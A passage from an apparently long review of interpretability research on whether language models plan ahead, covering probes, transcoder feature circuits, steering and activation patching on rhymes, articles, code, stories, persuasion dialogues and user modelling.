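They also tracked two of the properties through the response. Probe accuracy started high, dropped in the middle and rose again towards the end. They interpreted this as a global outline, followed by local writing and then convergence. But they reused probes fitted at the end of the prompt, so the drop may come partly from applying them to positions where the model arranges its information differently.

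The multiple-choice result may depend on easy questions, since Dong and colleagues used common-sense questions that a model may be able to answer as soon as it has read them. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that early hidden states can be used to predict the final answer on fairly simple tasks, but that on tasks combining several steps, hidden states can be nearly useless for predicting it until the last one or two steps of the written reasoning.

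### The next paragraph

In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the text of a whole paragraph from a model's hidden states at the blank line before it. Their main model was Llama-3.2-3B, a small chat model. In one method, they copied these hidden states into a run with an otherwise empty prompt and let the model write. In the other, they trained a linear map from the hidden states to a vector that summarises the next paragraph, then used a separate network to turn that vector into text.

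They compared the results with the real paragraph by cosine similarity, which is close to 1 for texts with nearly the same meaning. The copying method scored 0.43 and the linear map 0.55. Writing from an empty prompt scored 0.20, and adding the first five tokens of the real paragraph raised this to 0.50. When the model wrote the paragraph again from the full preceding text, it scored 0.82. The hidden states at the break were thus about as useful for recovering the paragraph as its first five tokens.

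They mostly recovered the subject. A model judge placed 76% of the linear map's paragraphs in at least a related field, compared with 4% for the empty prompt. Only 3% of the linear map's paragraphs matched the real paragraph in moderate detail, compared with 15% for the copying method. Pochinkov and colleagues also tried to recover an outline of the entire response from the end of the prompt, and usually recovered the general subject but few of the details.

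Information about the next topic also appeared late. In a test with Gemma-2-9B on 20 pairs of topics, text decoded from the tokens just before the paragraph break had a similarity of 0.12 to the second topic, which rose to 0.48 at the break. Pochinkov and colleagues describe the model as relatively myopic. Information that appears only when the next paragraph is due would come too late for a buyer who has to choose a question with a later offer in mind.

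They count any content as planning if it can be decoded before the model writes it, and acknowledge that a complex probe might infer plans that the model doesn't have. Their comparison with five revealed tokens doesn't rule this out, because the writer in that comparison saw none of the earlier paragraphs. The hidden states were computed from all of those paragraphs, which often make the next subject easy to guess.

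### Measuring the horizon with compressed codes

A large enough probe can also solve the task itself, for example by working out a route from a map and destination in the hidden state, even if the model hadn't. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) checked for this by varying the size of the probes it used on GPT-OSS-20B in a navigation task with four possible moves. The best probe predicted the next move 66.49% of the time (chance is 25%) and the next five moves in order 7.3% of the time (chance is about 0.1%). Larger probes did not consistently beat smaller ones, which suggests that the probes were not working out the routes themselves.

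In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) studied planning without training a probe on future text. They trained small models on several tasks and collected two sets of hidden states from each model. One set contained the states of all the prompt's tokens in every layer except the last. The other contained the last-layer state from which the model generated each token of its answer.

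A separate network then compressed each set into a single code from a fixed list. It learned to choose codes from which a decoder could reconstruct the original states as well as possible, so it had no incentive to work out the answer. Finally, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues counted how often each prompt code *a* occurred with each answer code *b*, and calculated their mutual information:

*I* = Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) log [ *p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*)) ]

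Mutual information measures how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose each side has two equally common codes. If the two sides' codes match half the time, the mutual information is 0. If they match 80% of the time, it is 0.28 bits, and if they always match, it is 1 bit.

On sentences from an invented grammar, the prompt's code was most informative about the first token of the continuation. Ten tokens later, the mutual information had fallen to about a fifth of its initial value. In another task, the prompt listed the links in a network of numbered points in random order, and the model had to write a path of four or six points from a fixed start to a fixed goal. Here the mutual information did not decay in the same way. On the four-point paths, the prompt's code was more informative about the third point than about the second. This would fit a model working backwards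 from the goal, as a person might.

Each network also had one decoy path and two correct paths with no intermediate points in common, so Ustaomeroglu and colleagues could test whether a model that wrote one correct path had also retained the other. With four-point paths, the prompt's code contained 7.60 times as much information about the unused correct path as about the decoy. With six-point paths, which the model solved 60% of the time, the ratio was 1.45. Training a model to predict several tokens at once raised its accuracy on six-point paths to 85% and the ratio to 1.82.

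This is closer to a comparison of alternative futures than anything the probes found, but a model could retain both options without weighing them against each other, for example by marking every point that lies on some route to the goal. The prompt's code also summarises even the lowest layers, which remain close to the raw input, so some of the shared information may be what the list of links already reveals about the answer before the model has worked anything out. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use mutual information only to compare cases within one task, not as a direct measure of planning.

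### What the text alone gives away

The main objection to reading these results as planning is that most of the studies did not compare their probes with predictions made from the text alone. Dong and colleagues compared their probes with chance, but a question such as "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?" invites a long answer from almost any chatbot. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that even a prompt's length alone predicts, better than chance, whether a model's first attempt at a program will be correct. Because a probe could succeed just by detecting length, the study removed the linear effect of length from each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state before fitting its probe.

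If a model picks the most probable token every time, as the models of Dong and colleagues did, the prompt and the weights determine the whole answer, so the future text is predictable in principle. The important question is how much of the work the model has already done. If a probe does better than a simple classifier that reads the text, the model has worked out something that the classifier missed.

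In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared how well later events in a story can be predicted from hidden states and from the text so far, using 2,000 stories by four models. Another language model divided the stories into events, about 12 per story, and labelled each event by what it changed: a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world. The researchers used probes to predict the labels of later events from the hidden states at the end of each event. They also fitted the same kind of classifier to numerical summaries of the story so far, which a separate model had produced from the text.

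They scored the predictions by average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and equals the label's frequency when every example gets the same prediction. The table gives the scores for the next event, averaged over the three labels. The third column shows the better of the two main text classifiers.

| Model | Constant guess | Text alone | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.472 | 0.611 | 0.701 |
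| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.430 | 0.602 | 0.643 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.472 | 0.673 | 0.754 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 0.466 | 0.575 | 0.656 |

For the next event, the text alone accounts for 57% to 81% of the probes' improvement over a constant guess. The probes predicted event types better than a constant guess up to at least four events ahead, which would count as planning four events ahead by the standard of Dong and colleagues. But from the second event onwards, they did not significantly beat both text classifiers in any of the four models. A better text classifier might also narrow the remaining gap for the next event, because one that used only recent text came closer to the probes in three of the models, though it still fell short.

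### Whether the model uses what a probe reads

A model may compute information that has no effect on what it writes. Hanna and Ameisen tested this for the animal stories of Dong and colleagues. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. They kept the cases with the four most common animals and trained probes to predict the animal from the hidden states at the last token of the prompt. The original result held up in Llama-3-8B, one of the models in the original study, where the probes reached F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 in every layer but the first. (F1 combines the rates of missed cases and false alarms, and is 1 for a perfect classifier.)

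Hanna and Ameisen then paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal. In every layer, they replaced the hidden states at the last token of the first prompt with those from the second. If the information the probe read determined the animal, the model should have written the second prompt's animal. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases, and usually it still wrote its original animal. Some of those matches may be accidental, because the replacement could have disrupted the model and led it to write one of a few common animals, which happened to be the right one.

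They also point out that little in the sentences' wording fit the chosen animal in particular. In one example, "a small, curious fox" darted into a garage, but many other animals could be small and curious. The wording shows no sign of the backward planning that their definition requires.

The experiment is strong evidence that the model does not store its choice in the probed state. It is weaker evidence that the model had made no choice, because the swap changed only the last token of the prompt. The model could still attend to the original opening sentence and work out the same animal from it. Hanna and Ameisen note that Llama-3-8B responded to the swap more than the other models did, and that several features might have to change together.

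The paper by Dong and colleagues appeared before this test and does not address it directly, but it lists the causal link between the representations and the text as a primary challenge for future work. Part of the disagreement is about the word "planning". Dong and colleagues use it whenever a probe succeeds, while Hanna and Ameisen reserve it for representations that shape the text.

Jung and colleagues also found that accurate predictions from hidden states do not guarantee control over the text. They turned their probe for changes in relationships into a steering vector and added it at every token while the model wrote new stories. In OLMo, at the second-highest strength, adding the vector raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24. Gemma's hidden states had given the most accurate predictions of the four models, but at higher strengths,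 adding and subtracting its vector both made such events rarer, and much of the text broke down.

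## Experiments that alter a suspected plan

The best-known evidence that a language model plans its words comes from a single rhyming couplet. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to improvise, writing most of the line without a rhyme in mind and finding one only at the end.

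Breaking the model's internal activity down into features for recognisable concepts showed that it represented "rabbit" at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it", which ended the first line, activated features for words that rhyme with it, including "rabbit" and "habit". These word features were active only at the line break, but they raised the probability of "rabbit" at the end of the second line.

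Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the "rabbit" features, and the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The middle of the line changed as well as its ending, from "like a starving", which suits an animal, to "a powerful", which suits a habit. They found that the "rabbit" features had activated features for comparisons, which made "like" more probable, and that this explained part of the change. The "rabbit" representation therefore met both conditions for latent planning, because it caused the final word and shaped the words before it.

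In another test, they suppressed both candidates and added a feature for "green" from a different poem. This changed the line's last word only when they made the edit at the line break. They also added a feature for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. It often wrote a line that suited the new word. For example, after a first line about the moon's gentle light, it described light falling on "the path of a lone white rabbit".

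The 70% result shows that Claude can write towards a word once researchers have inserted a representation of it. It is less clear how often the model does this without intervention. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because their tools missed the features in the other poems or because the model does not always plan. They also report that their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are successful cases.

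### Transcoders and feature circuits

Claude's weights are not public, so outside researchers could not repeat the experiment on the same model. Hanna and Ameisen looked for similar mechanisms in Qwen3, an open family of models, at five sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

Their main tool was the transcoder. The numbers inside the small network in each layer are hard to interpret because each one responds to many unrelated things. A transcoder is a substitute network that researchers train to turn the same input into nearly the same output, by way of a much longer list of numbers that are almost all zero:

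*z* = *f*(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁)

*h*′ = *W*₂*z* + *b*₂

Here *h* is the input, *h*′ approximates the original network's output, and *f* turns negative numbers into zeros. Each entry in *z* is a feature, and the Qwen3 transcoders have 163,840 features per layer. To label a feature, researchers read the texts on which it is most active and check which tokens it makes more likely.

A feature circuit is a diagram of how the active features affect one another and the next token for one input. Hanna and Ameisen computed it by replacing the small networks with transcoders, adding back the difference between the networks' outputs and the transcoders' outputs, and holding the model's attention patterns fixed. The remaining calculation is linear, so each feature's contribution to another can be calculated exactly. Suppose a feature for "accountant" has an activation of 4 and the output vector (1, 0.5), and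 a later feature at the same token has the input vector (0.5, 2). The first feature then adds 4 × (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 2) = 6 to the input of the second.

A circuit traced with attention held fixed leaves out any effect that features have on where the model attends. It is therefore a hypothesis, which researchers test by editing features in the real model.

### Planning one word ahead

In Hanna and Ameisen's simplest task, language models had to choose between "a" and "an" after unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". They used 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 105 called for "an".

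All the models handled "a" well. The two smallest never wrote "an", the 4B and 8B models sometimes did, and the 14B model did so in over 80% of the cases that required it. In a second task, the models had to complete a sentence about two cats after one had gone away. The smallest got the number right but wrote "there are 1", so the smaller models' trouble was not simply ignorance of the answer.

In the 14B model's circuit for the accountant sentence, features for accounting were already active at "is" and activated further features that promote "an". To test this mechanism across the whole dataset, Hanna and Ameisen counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active at the last token of the prompt and either promoted the expected noun or responded mainly to texts containing it.

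They first set these features to zero in examples that a model got right. This lowered the probability of the correct article only where that article was "an". They then multiplied the features by five in examples that a model got wrong. The probability of "an" rose sharply where it was correct, while the results for "a" hardly changed. This makes sense if "a" is the default and the model needs a plan only to choose "an". They used randomly chosen features as a control. Removing these occasionally did harm, but boosting them did not help.

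The boost also worked in the 4B and 8B models, which often fail the task. Those models had far fewer planning features active when they failed than when they succeeded. The mechanism seems to be present in these models but not reliably active.

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the planning features affect the next word directly. The output of the "accountant" feature, for example, might resemble the model's stored vector for "an", in which case boosting the feature would raise the score of "an" without any planning. They repeated the edits while freezing all other features, so that only direct effects remained. Removing the planning features then did much less damage, and boosting them hurt as often as it helped. Most of the original effect must therefore have passed through intermediate features, such as those that promote "an".

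Another objection is that the model may treat "an accountant" as one long word. The researchers reply that the same kind of mechanism appeared in "there is 1 dog", where that explanation is much less plausible. The mechanism does not extend to every language. With the Spanish articles "el" and "la", the models had few planning features, and editing them did little. Chinese nouns require particular measure words, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". In a test of only ten sentences, swapping in another noun's features produced that noun's measure word in up to 52.2% of cases.

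### Planning a line ahead

Choosing between "a" and "an" involves looking only one word ahead. To test planning over a longer span, Hanna and Ameisen had the Qwen3 models complete 985 couplets. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if matching vowels counted as a rhyme.

The circuits showed little sign of a planned word at the start of the second line. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending made the model attend back to the end of the first line, which brought in features for the rhyming sound. Boosting the end-detecting features early in the line made the larger models rhyme more than two tokens too soon. Suppressing them reduced rhyming to below 20% in every model except the smallest, on couplets that the models normally rhymed.

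They also edited the rhyme itself. At the end of the first line, they reversed the features for the original sound and added those of another couplet at seven times their normal strength. The 8B and 14B models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The 14B model normally rhymes only 60% of the time, so this is fairly strong evidence of forward planning, because the representation at the end of the first line affects a word several tokens later.

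The evidence for backward planning was weak. The edit changed the intermediate words as well as the rhyme, but the new words did not make the new rhyme any more likely than the original words did. When Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original and the edited line and had the model fill it in, with the edit still active, it produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases.

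The models may have planned some short phrases. In a minority of couplets, a feature for a specific word such as "night" was active before the model began the phrase "in the night". Adding such features while the models continued children's stories sometimes produced fitting phrases, such as "a recurring dream". But only 10% of the 14B model's outputs contained the target word, remained coherent and adapted the preceding words to it.

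### Where models keep a rhyme

Ma and Rui studied where a model stores information about its upcoming rhyme, using a simpler method without transcoders. They compared 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters.

They first trained probes to predict the rhyming word from the hidden state at the line break, using 1,000 couplets for training and 200 for testing. The word came eight tokens later on average. Their probes had failed at that distance on general text, but did far better on couplets. Probes at the line break were also more accurate than probes at the first token of the new line, by 0.11 in the smallest Gemma-3 model and 0.38 in the largest. In the other two families, the line break had a clear advantage only in the largest model.

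A probe could succeed here just because attention carries the sound of the preceding word into the hidden state at the line break. Ma and Rui therefore used activation patching. In one example, they ran a model on a first line that ended in "fright" and replaced hidden states with those from a version that ended in "fear". After a successful swap, the model wrote "and hoped that someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear". The table shows how often the model switched to the other rhyme when they replaced the states in all layers at one token. Each figure comes from 100 completions.

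| Model | Swap at the last word | Swap at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15% | 2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3 3B | 87% | 0% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
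| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B uses what it stores at the line break. The other models use the rhyming word itself throughout the second line. When one layer was replaced at a time in Gemma-3-27B, swaps at the last word worked in early layers. Around layer 30 they stopped working, and swaps at the line break began to work, peaking at 63% in layer 33.

Ma and Rui traced this transfer to five attention heads, the separate units that make up each layer's attention mechanism. They recorded these heads' outputs at the line break when only the last word's state was changed, then inserted just those outputs. This produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, which is about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole hidden state in the best layer. Random sets of heads had no effect.

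The result comes from only five pairs of prompts, and the success rate in layer 33 ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. A check with steering vectors used many more prompts and singled out the same model. Ma and Rui measured only whether the rhyme changed, so their experiment does not show that the intermediate words led up to the rhyme. They also note that the model may normally rely on this representation less than it does when researchers insert a different one.

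### Steering rhymes and answers in 23 models

Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and concluded that implicit planning is a universal mechanism, which is the broadest claim in this literature.

They used difference-of-means steering. For each of ten rhyming sounds, they collected 85 first lines to compute the vectors and 20 for testing. To change a couplet's rhyme from "-ick" to "-ain", they added 1.5 times the difference between the two sounds' average activations at a single token. Steering at the last word of the first line produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed, except in a few models that already rhymed poorly. Steering at the line break worked well only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Two groups have therefore independently found that Gemma3 27B uses the line break.

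Steering at the last word of the first line is weak evidence of planning by itself. It may only make the model treat the line as if it had ended in "rain", and any model that can rhyme must use the line's last word somehow. A change in the words between that word and the rhyme is stronger evidence. After a line ending in "brick", Gemma2 9B wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When steered towards "-ain", it preferred "enduring sun and rain".

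All 23 models recovered the intended rhyme more often than chance when the final word was removed and the first line was hidden. They did about as well on lines written under steering. The first line was the same with and without steering, which rules out the explanation that its subject had made certain endings likely.

The models may still not have chosen a particular word in advance. In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads repeatedly attend to the end of the first line, and the information they copy matters mostly towards the end of the second. In four couplets, inserting the steered output of these two heads alone reproduced 59% to 93% of the steering effect. A model could prepare for a rhyme by repeatedly retrieving the required sound and favouring phrases that tend to lead to it.

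Attempts to steer towards a specific word support this interpretation. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer models towards either "light" or "night", they changed a word's probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. Lindsey and colleagues made Claude end its line with a chosen word in 70% of poems, even though some of the chosen words did not rhyme. This may be because Claude plans for particular words while the open models mostly track a sound, but the two groups also used different kinds of edit.

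Gemma3 27B also stores the rhyme sound in more than one place. It still rhymed well when the researchers blocked its attention to just the last word or just the line break, and failed only when they blocked both. A researcher who removes a suspected plan from one token and sees no change may therefore have missed a second copy.

Maar and colleagues found similar effects in question answering. When the expected answer was "an elephant" and they steered a model towards "whale" before it began to answer, it wrote "a" more often and "an" less often. The choice of article shifted in the expected direction in all 23 models.

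A stricter test on Gemma3 27B used questions such as how many keys remain if four out of seven are lost. The model normally answers "Now there are 3". When steered towards an answer of 1, it wrote "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. The word "is" could have caused the wrong number, but the model never wrote "1" when it was given "is" without steering. The steering vector must therefore have changed the answer itself as well as the verb. This question was unusually responsive to steering, which changed the number in at most 9% of cases across the test set.

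### Separating plans from improvisation in code

Nainani and colleagues built a procedure that looks for plans without knowing in advance which word a model might be planning. They applied it to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, using features similar to those of a transcoder. Testing every feature at every token would take too long, so the procedure narrows the search:

1. It finds a set of 20,000 to 30,000 feature activations that together account for at least 60% of the model's prediction of the next token.
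2. It keeps those that promote a token which appears later in the output, and groups the ones that point to the same token.
3. It suppresses each group, and counts it as a plan if both the later token and the text leading up to it change.
4. It labels the remaining features as improvisation if suppressing them matters only just before the later token appears.

Gemma-2-2B completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and the procedure found no plan at any point in the line. Features for the sound of "had to grab it" and for the compulsion it expresses combined to produce "habit" only when the model reached that word.

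The model did seem to plan in some programming tasks. When asked to build the largest number from a list of digits, it began its code with "digits", and a feature for "sort" was already active. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed that feature, the model started with a different variable, never sorted the digits and failed the task. Of 60 tasks that the instruction-tuned model could solve, they classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and gave the other 36 neither label.

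Some of the positive cases look doubtful. In a task about tetrahedral numbers, the supposed plan for the digit "2" began in the model's first layer, at the word "find" in the instructions. A layer that early has combined very little of the text. Suppressing a feature there may have changed the code by changing how the model interpreted the task, rather than by removing a plan. Nainani and colleagues acknowledge that some features that pass their test respond to several unrelated things.

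### Why the studies disagree

The disagreement comes partly from definitions. Maar and colleagues count a representation of any property of a later word as a plan, so a rhyming sound is enough. Nainani and colleagues require a representation of a specific later token, so the sound features they found in Gemma-2-2B could not qualify as a plan, no matter how early they were active.

The tests for backward planning also differ in sensitivity. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line visible and kept steering while the model filled in the last word of the second, so the model had the new sound available regardless of the second line's wording. Maar and colleagues hid the first line, so only the second line's wording could suggest a rhyme. Wording that slightly favoured the planned ending could therefore pass Maar and colleagues' test but make no measurable difference in Hanna and Ameisen's.

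Ma and Rui gave 14 models the same test and only Gemma-3-27B responded, so definitions cannot explain the difference. Size alone doesn't explain it either, because Llama-3 70B is much larger and did not respond. Nor does tokenization alone. Gemma models process the comma and the line break as separate tokens, while the other families combine them, but the smaller Gemma-3 models did not respond. Ma and Rui leave the cause open.

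In small models, steering at the line break has consistently failed to change the rhyme. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tested four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Of 444 attempts to steer towards another rhyme, 247 had a detectable effect, and in all 247 the effective position was the last token before the rhyming word. Steering at the line break had only a brief effect. In 703 of 720 samples, the added word became the first word of the new line, and the rhyme at the end stayed the same.

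Jacopin also replaced the entire hidden state at the line break, in every layer, so the test didn't depend on having found the right features. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the swap. The paper treats this as a limit on where Claude's mechanism occurs, not as a refutation of it. The paper also found that even random features had their strongest effect at a single position, which weakens one argument for planning. An edit that works in only one place is weak evidence of planning unless that place is well before the planned word.

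Whether a model plans also depends on the task. Gemma-2-2B improvised the couplet but appeared to plan in code, and Qwen3 14B planned for "an" but hardly at all for a whole line. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that models learn planning piecemeal, starting with cases that are common in training and require little computation. If so, a model's skill with rhymes is weak evidence of how it negotiates.

*Before the Choice* (2026) lists three reasons why a hidden state might reveal a possible future: the state describes the present situation, from which the future follows; the model has worked out the consequences of its options; or the probe has learned to reconstruct the future itself. If editing the state changes the output, the probe cannot be the whole explanation, but this result does not by itself distinguish between the other two. The Claude result is stronger evidence of planning than last-word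 steering in 23 models, because changing "rabbit" at the line break alters something the model has derived from the situation, while changing the sound of the last word alters the situation itself.

### Longer spans and written plans

Later causal studies of longer spans have not found a comparable plan. Jung and colleagues, for example, steered OLMo's stories at every token, which can change later events even if the model never plans them. A test of planning would edit the model once, near the start, and check whether a particular later event changed along with the scenes that prepare for it.

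Models that reason in writing may keep their plans mainly in the text. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studied agents moving around a simple grid. Editing their written reasoning strongly redirected the actions they preferred, and was much more effective than editing a hidden representation that predicted how decisively they would act. The study edited only one hidden representation, so others might matter more. If the result carries over to conversation, a negotiator model that writes "find out why she is selling, then offer a quick collection" would be easier to redirect by editing that sentence than by editing its hidden states.

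None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026. Editing hidden states requires access to a model's internals, which companies keep private for their best systems, and the open models in these studies are much weaker. Signs of planning generally increased with size within a model family, so failing to find them in a 2B or 14B model is weak evidence that a frontier model lacks them.

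### Whether training on a model's own outputs encourages planning

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning depends on more than model size. They argue that backward planning is hard to learn because a model needs a separate method for each kind of preparation. Choosing "an" to precede "accountant", for example, has little in common with setting up a rhyme. A model may therefore learn backward planning only after exhausting simpler ways to improve its predictions. Reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs may add the pressure to plan that ordinary pretraining lacks, because the model has to continue from its own words even when it chose them badly.

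Available comparisons give this hypothesis mixed support. Maar and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models generally scored higher than their base models on measures of planning. Hanna and Ameisen found no consistent advantage. The base versions of Qwen3 were slightly better at choosing between "a" and "an", but the tuned versions were better at choosing between "is" and "are".

The base version of Gemma-2-2B solved all 11 programming tasks that the tuned model had improvised, but only 7 of the 13 that the tuned model had planned. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. The base model often did plan, but towards the wrong target. In the tetrahedral task, it had features for both the correct "2" and a mistaken minus sign, and it produced the right formula once Nainani and colleagues suppressed the minus sign. They conclude that tuning refines plans that pretraining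 has already made possible.

These comparisons don't isolate the cause that Hanna and Ameisen propose, because instruction tuning usually mixes imitation of good answers with training on the model's own answers. A direct test would train two copies of one base model on the same tasks, one by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning on its own outputs. If the hypothesis is right, suppressing a future word should disturb the preceding text more in the second copy, which had to continue from its own mistakes during training.

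## What hidden states reveal about the course of a conversation

The experiments on rhymes and code involved no second speaker. A buyer who plans across turns has to follow how the conversation is going, form a view of the seller and anticipate her replies. Probes can recover a good deal about the conversation so far and the other speaker from a model's hidden states, but there is much less evidence that models look ahead to later turns.

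### Reading persuasion turn by turn

*How Do LLMs Persuade?* (Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana, 2025) used probes on Llama-3.2-3B to follow attempts at persuasion. One probe predicted whether the attempt would succeed. Another classified the persuader's strategy as an appeal to logic, emotion or credibility, and five more estimated personality traits such as agreeableness and neuroticism. GPT-4o wrote the training conversations, about 100 for each class. The probes read Llama's hidden states in layer 26 as it processed the transcripts. Llama did not take part in any of the conversations.

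The researchers tested the probes on two collections of conversations. PersuasionForGood contains the human charity appeals, which average about 20 turns. In DailyPersuasion, GPT models play both speakers and get straight to the argument, and the conversations last about 10 turns. Most persuasion attempts in both collections succeed, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 write more failed attempts.

They then gave Llama each conversation up to the first turn, up to the second, and so on, and scored the probe at each point by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

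In the human conversations, the score was highest at turns 8, 10 and 12, when people typically said whether they would donate. It was lower during the opening small talk and fell again as the conversations were ending. In DailyPersuasion, it stayed low for most of the conversation and reached 1 at the second-to-last turn.

These peaks coincide with the moment of persuasion. GPT-4.1 labelled that moment in 156 conversations, and it fell mostly at the final turn in DailyPersuasion and across the middle turns in PersuasionForGood. The first author checked a sample of these labels and agreed with all of them in DailyPersuasion and 22 of 26 in PersuasionForGood. If Llama's hidden states had encoded the outcome in advance, the probe should have predicted it accurately before people announced their decisions.

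The probe's estimate falls during the goodbyes, even though the person had already agreed to donate at turn 10. The probe therefore seems to respond partly to the tone of the latest messages. In one failed attempt, its estimate dropped sharply when the person wrote "I just can't see doing that", then rose again at "Have a nice day!"

The perfect score one turn before the end is less of a forecast than it appears. In one DailyPersuasion conversation, most readers could guess the ending by the second-last turn. A friend urges Sam to volunteer at a food bank, Sam says that it sounds more doable and might be worth a try, the friend offers reassurance, and Sam agrees.

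The personality probes came closer to giving early warning of failure. Jaipersaud and colleagues predicted failure whenever estimated agreeableness was below 0.2 or estimated neuroticism was above 0.8. At turns 3 to 5, well before most decisions, this rule caught a large share of the failures with few false alarms. But the probes may only have detected early reluctance. In one failed conversation shown in the paper, the neuroticism estimate was highest at turns 2 to 5, when the person was already declining to donate. GPT-4.1 also wrote some of the failed conversations, and its reluctant characters may show their reluctance sooner than real people do. The opposite rule, high agreeableness and low neuroticism, did not identify successes well.

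The results for strategy are harder to interpret because GPT-4 and a human annotator often disagreed about which strategy a message used (κ = 0.33). The researchers therefore compared the probe with another model, GPT-4.1-Nano. At most turns, the probe matched GPT-4.1-Nano's mix of strategies more closely than Llama did when asked directly. Both methods found that appeals to credibility dominated.

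Asking Llama directly whether the persuasion had worked produced peaks at nearly the same turns as the probe. This result gives no evidence that the hidden states contained a forecast the model could not report. The study also included no classifier that read only the text, so it is unclear how much information Llama's hidden states added beyond the text itself.

The main limitation for studying planning is that Llama had no goal in these conversations and no next message to choose. The probes could therefore show that it tracked other speakers' conversations, but not whether it plans its own messages. A more direct study would probe a model while it is persuading someone, and test whether its hidden states at turn 3 predict its strategy at turn 7 better than the text does.

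### A readable model of the user

An earlier study, *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024), probed and changed the internal representation of the user in LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chat model. The researchers trained probes to read the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the model's hidden states, using 13,900 conversations in which language models played both the user and the chatbot.

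The reading probes were trained on the hidden state at the end of an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", which was added after the user's last message. The control probes were trained on the hidden state at the end of the user's message itself, where the model is preparing to reply.

They then added each probe's direction to the hidden states in ten middle and late layers, at every step of the reply. For each attribute, they asked the model 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They steered the model to answer each question for two opposite kinds of user, and GPT-4 had to tell which reply was meant for which user, a task where guessing would succeed half the time.

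| Attribute | Accuracy, reading probe | Accuracy, control probe | Successful edits, reading probe | Successful edits, control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 96% | 90% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 91% | 80% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 93% | 87% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 95% | 93% | 97% |

The reading probes were better than the control probes at identifying the user but worse at changing the reply. Chen and colleagues suggest that the control probes changed the reply more effectively because they were trained on hidden states from a model about to answer many different requests. In studies of planning, the probe that predicts a future event most accurately may likewise not be the best one for testing whether the model uses that information.

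The edits changed the substance of the replies as well as their tone. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the unedited model suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, the model said there were no direct flights. In a later study with 19 participants, one person asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, and the same edit cut the trip to eight days.

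The participants, mostly students and researchers, saw the model's estimates on a dashboard as they chatted. After six turns, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Averaged over all turns, the estimates were more accurate for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). Even a wrong estimate could help explain a reply. For example, one man was getting suggestions for dresses and saw on the dashboard that the model had estimated he was a woman.

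A planner would need a model of the other speaker much like this one. But the experiment tested only the reply the chatbot wrote while the edit was active, not whether its model of the user at one turn leads it to prepare something for a later turn.

### From a view of the partner to a choice of move

Research since then has moved from users' demographics to opponents' strategies, which are closer to what a negotiator needs to know. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, studied three open models with 20 to 70 billion parameters in repeated two-player games, a form of poker, and a word game in which one player hides that they don't know the secret word. They trained probes on the models' hidden states to predict what the models could not see, such as an opponent's card or strategy.

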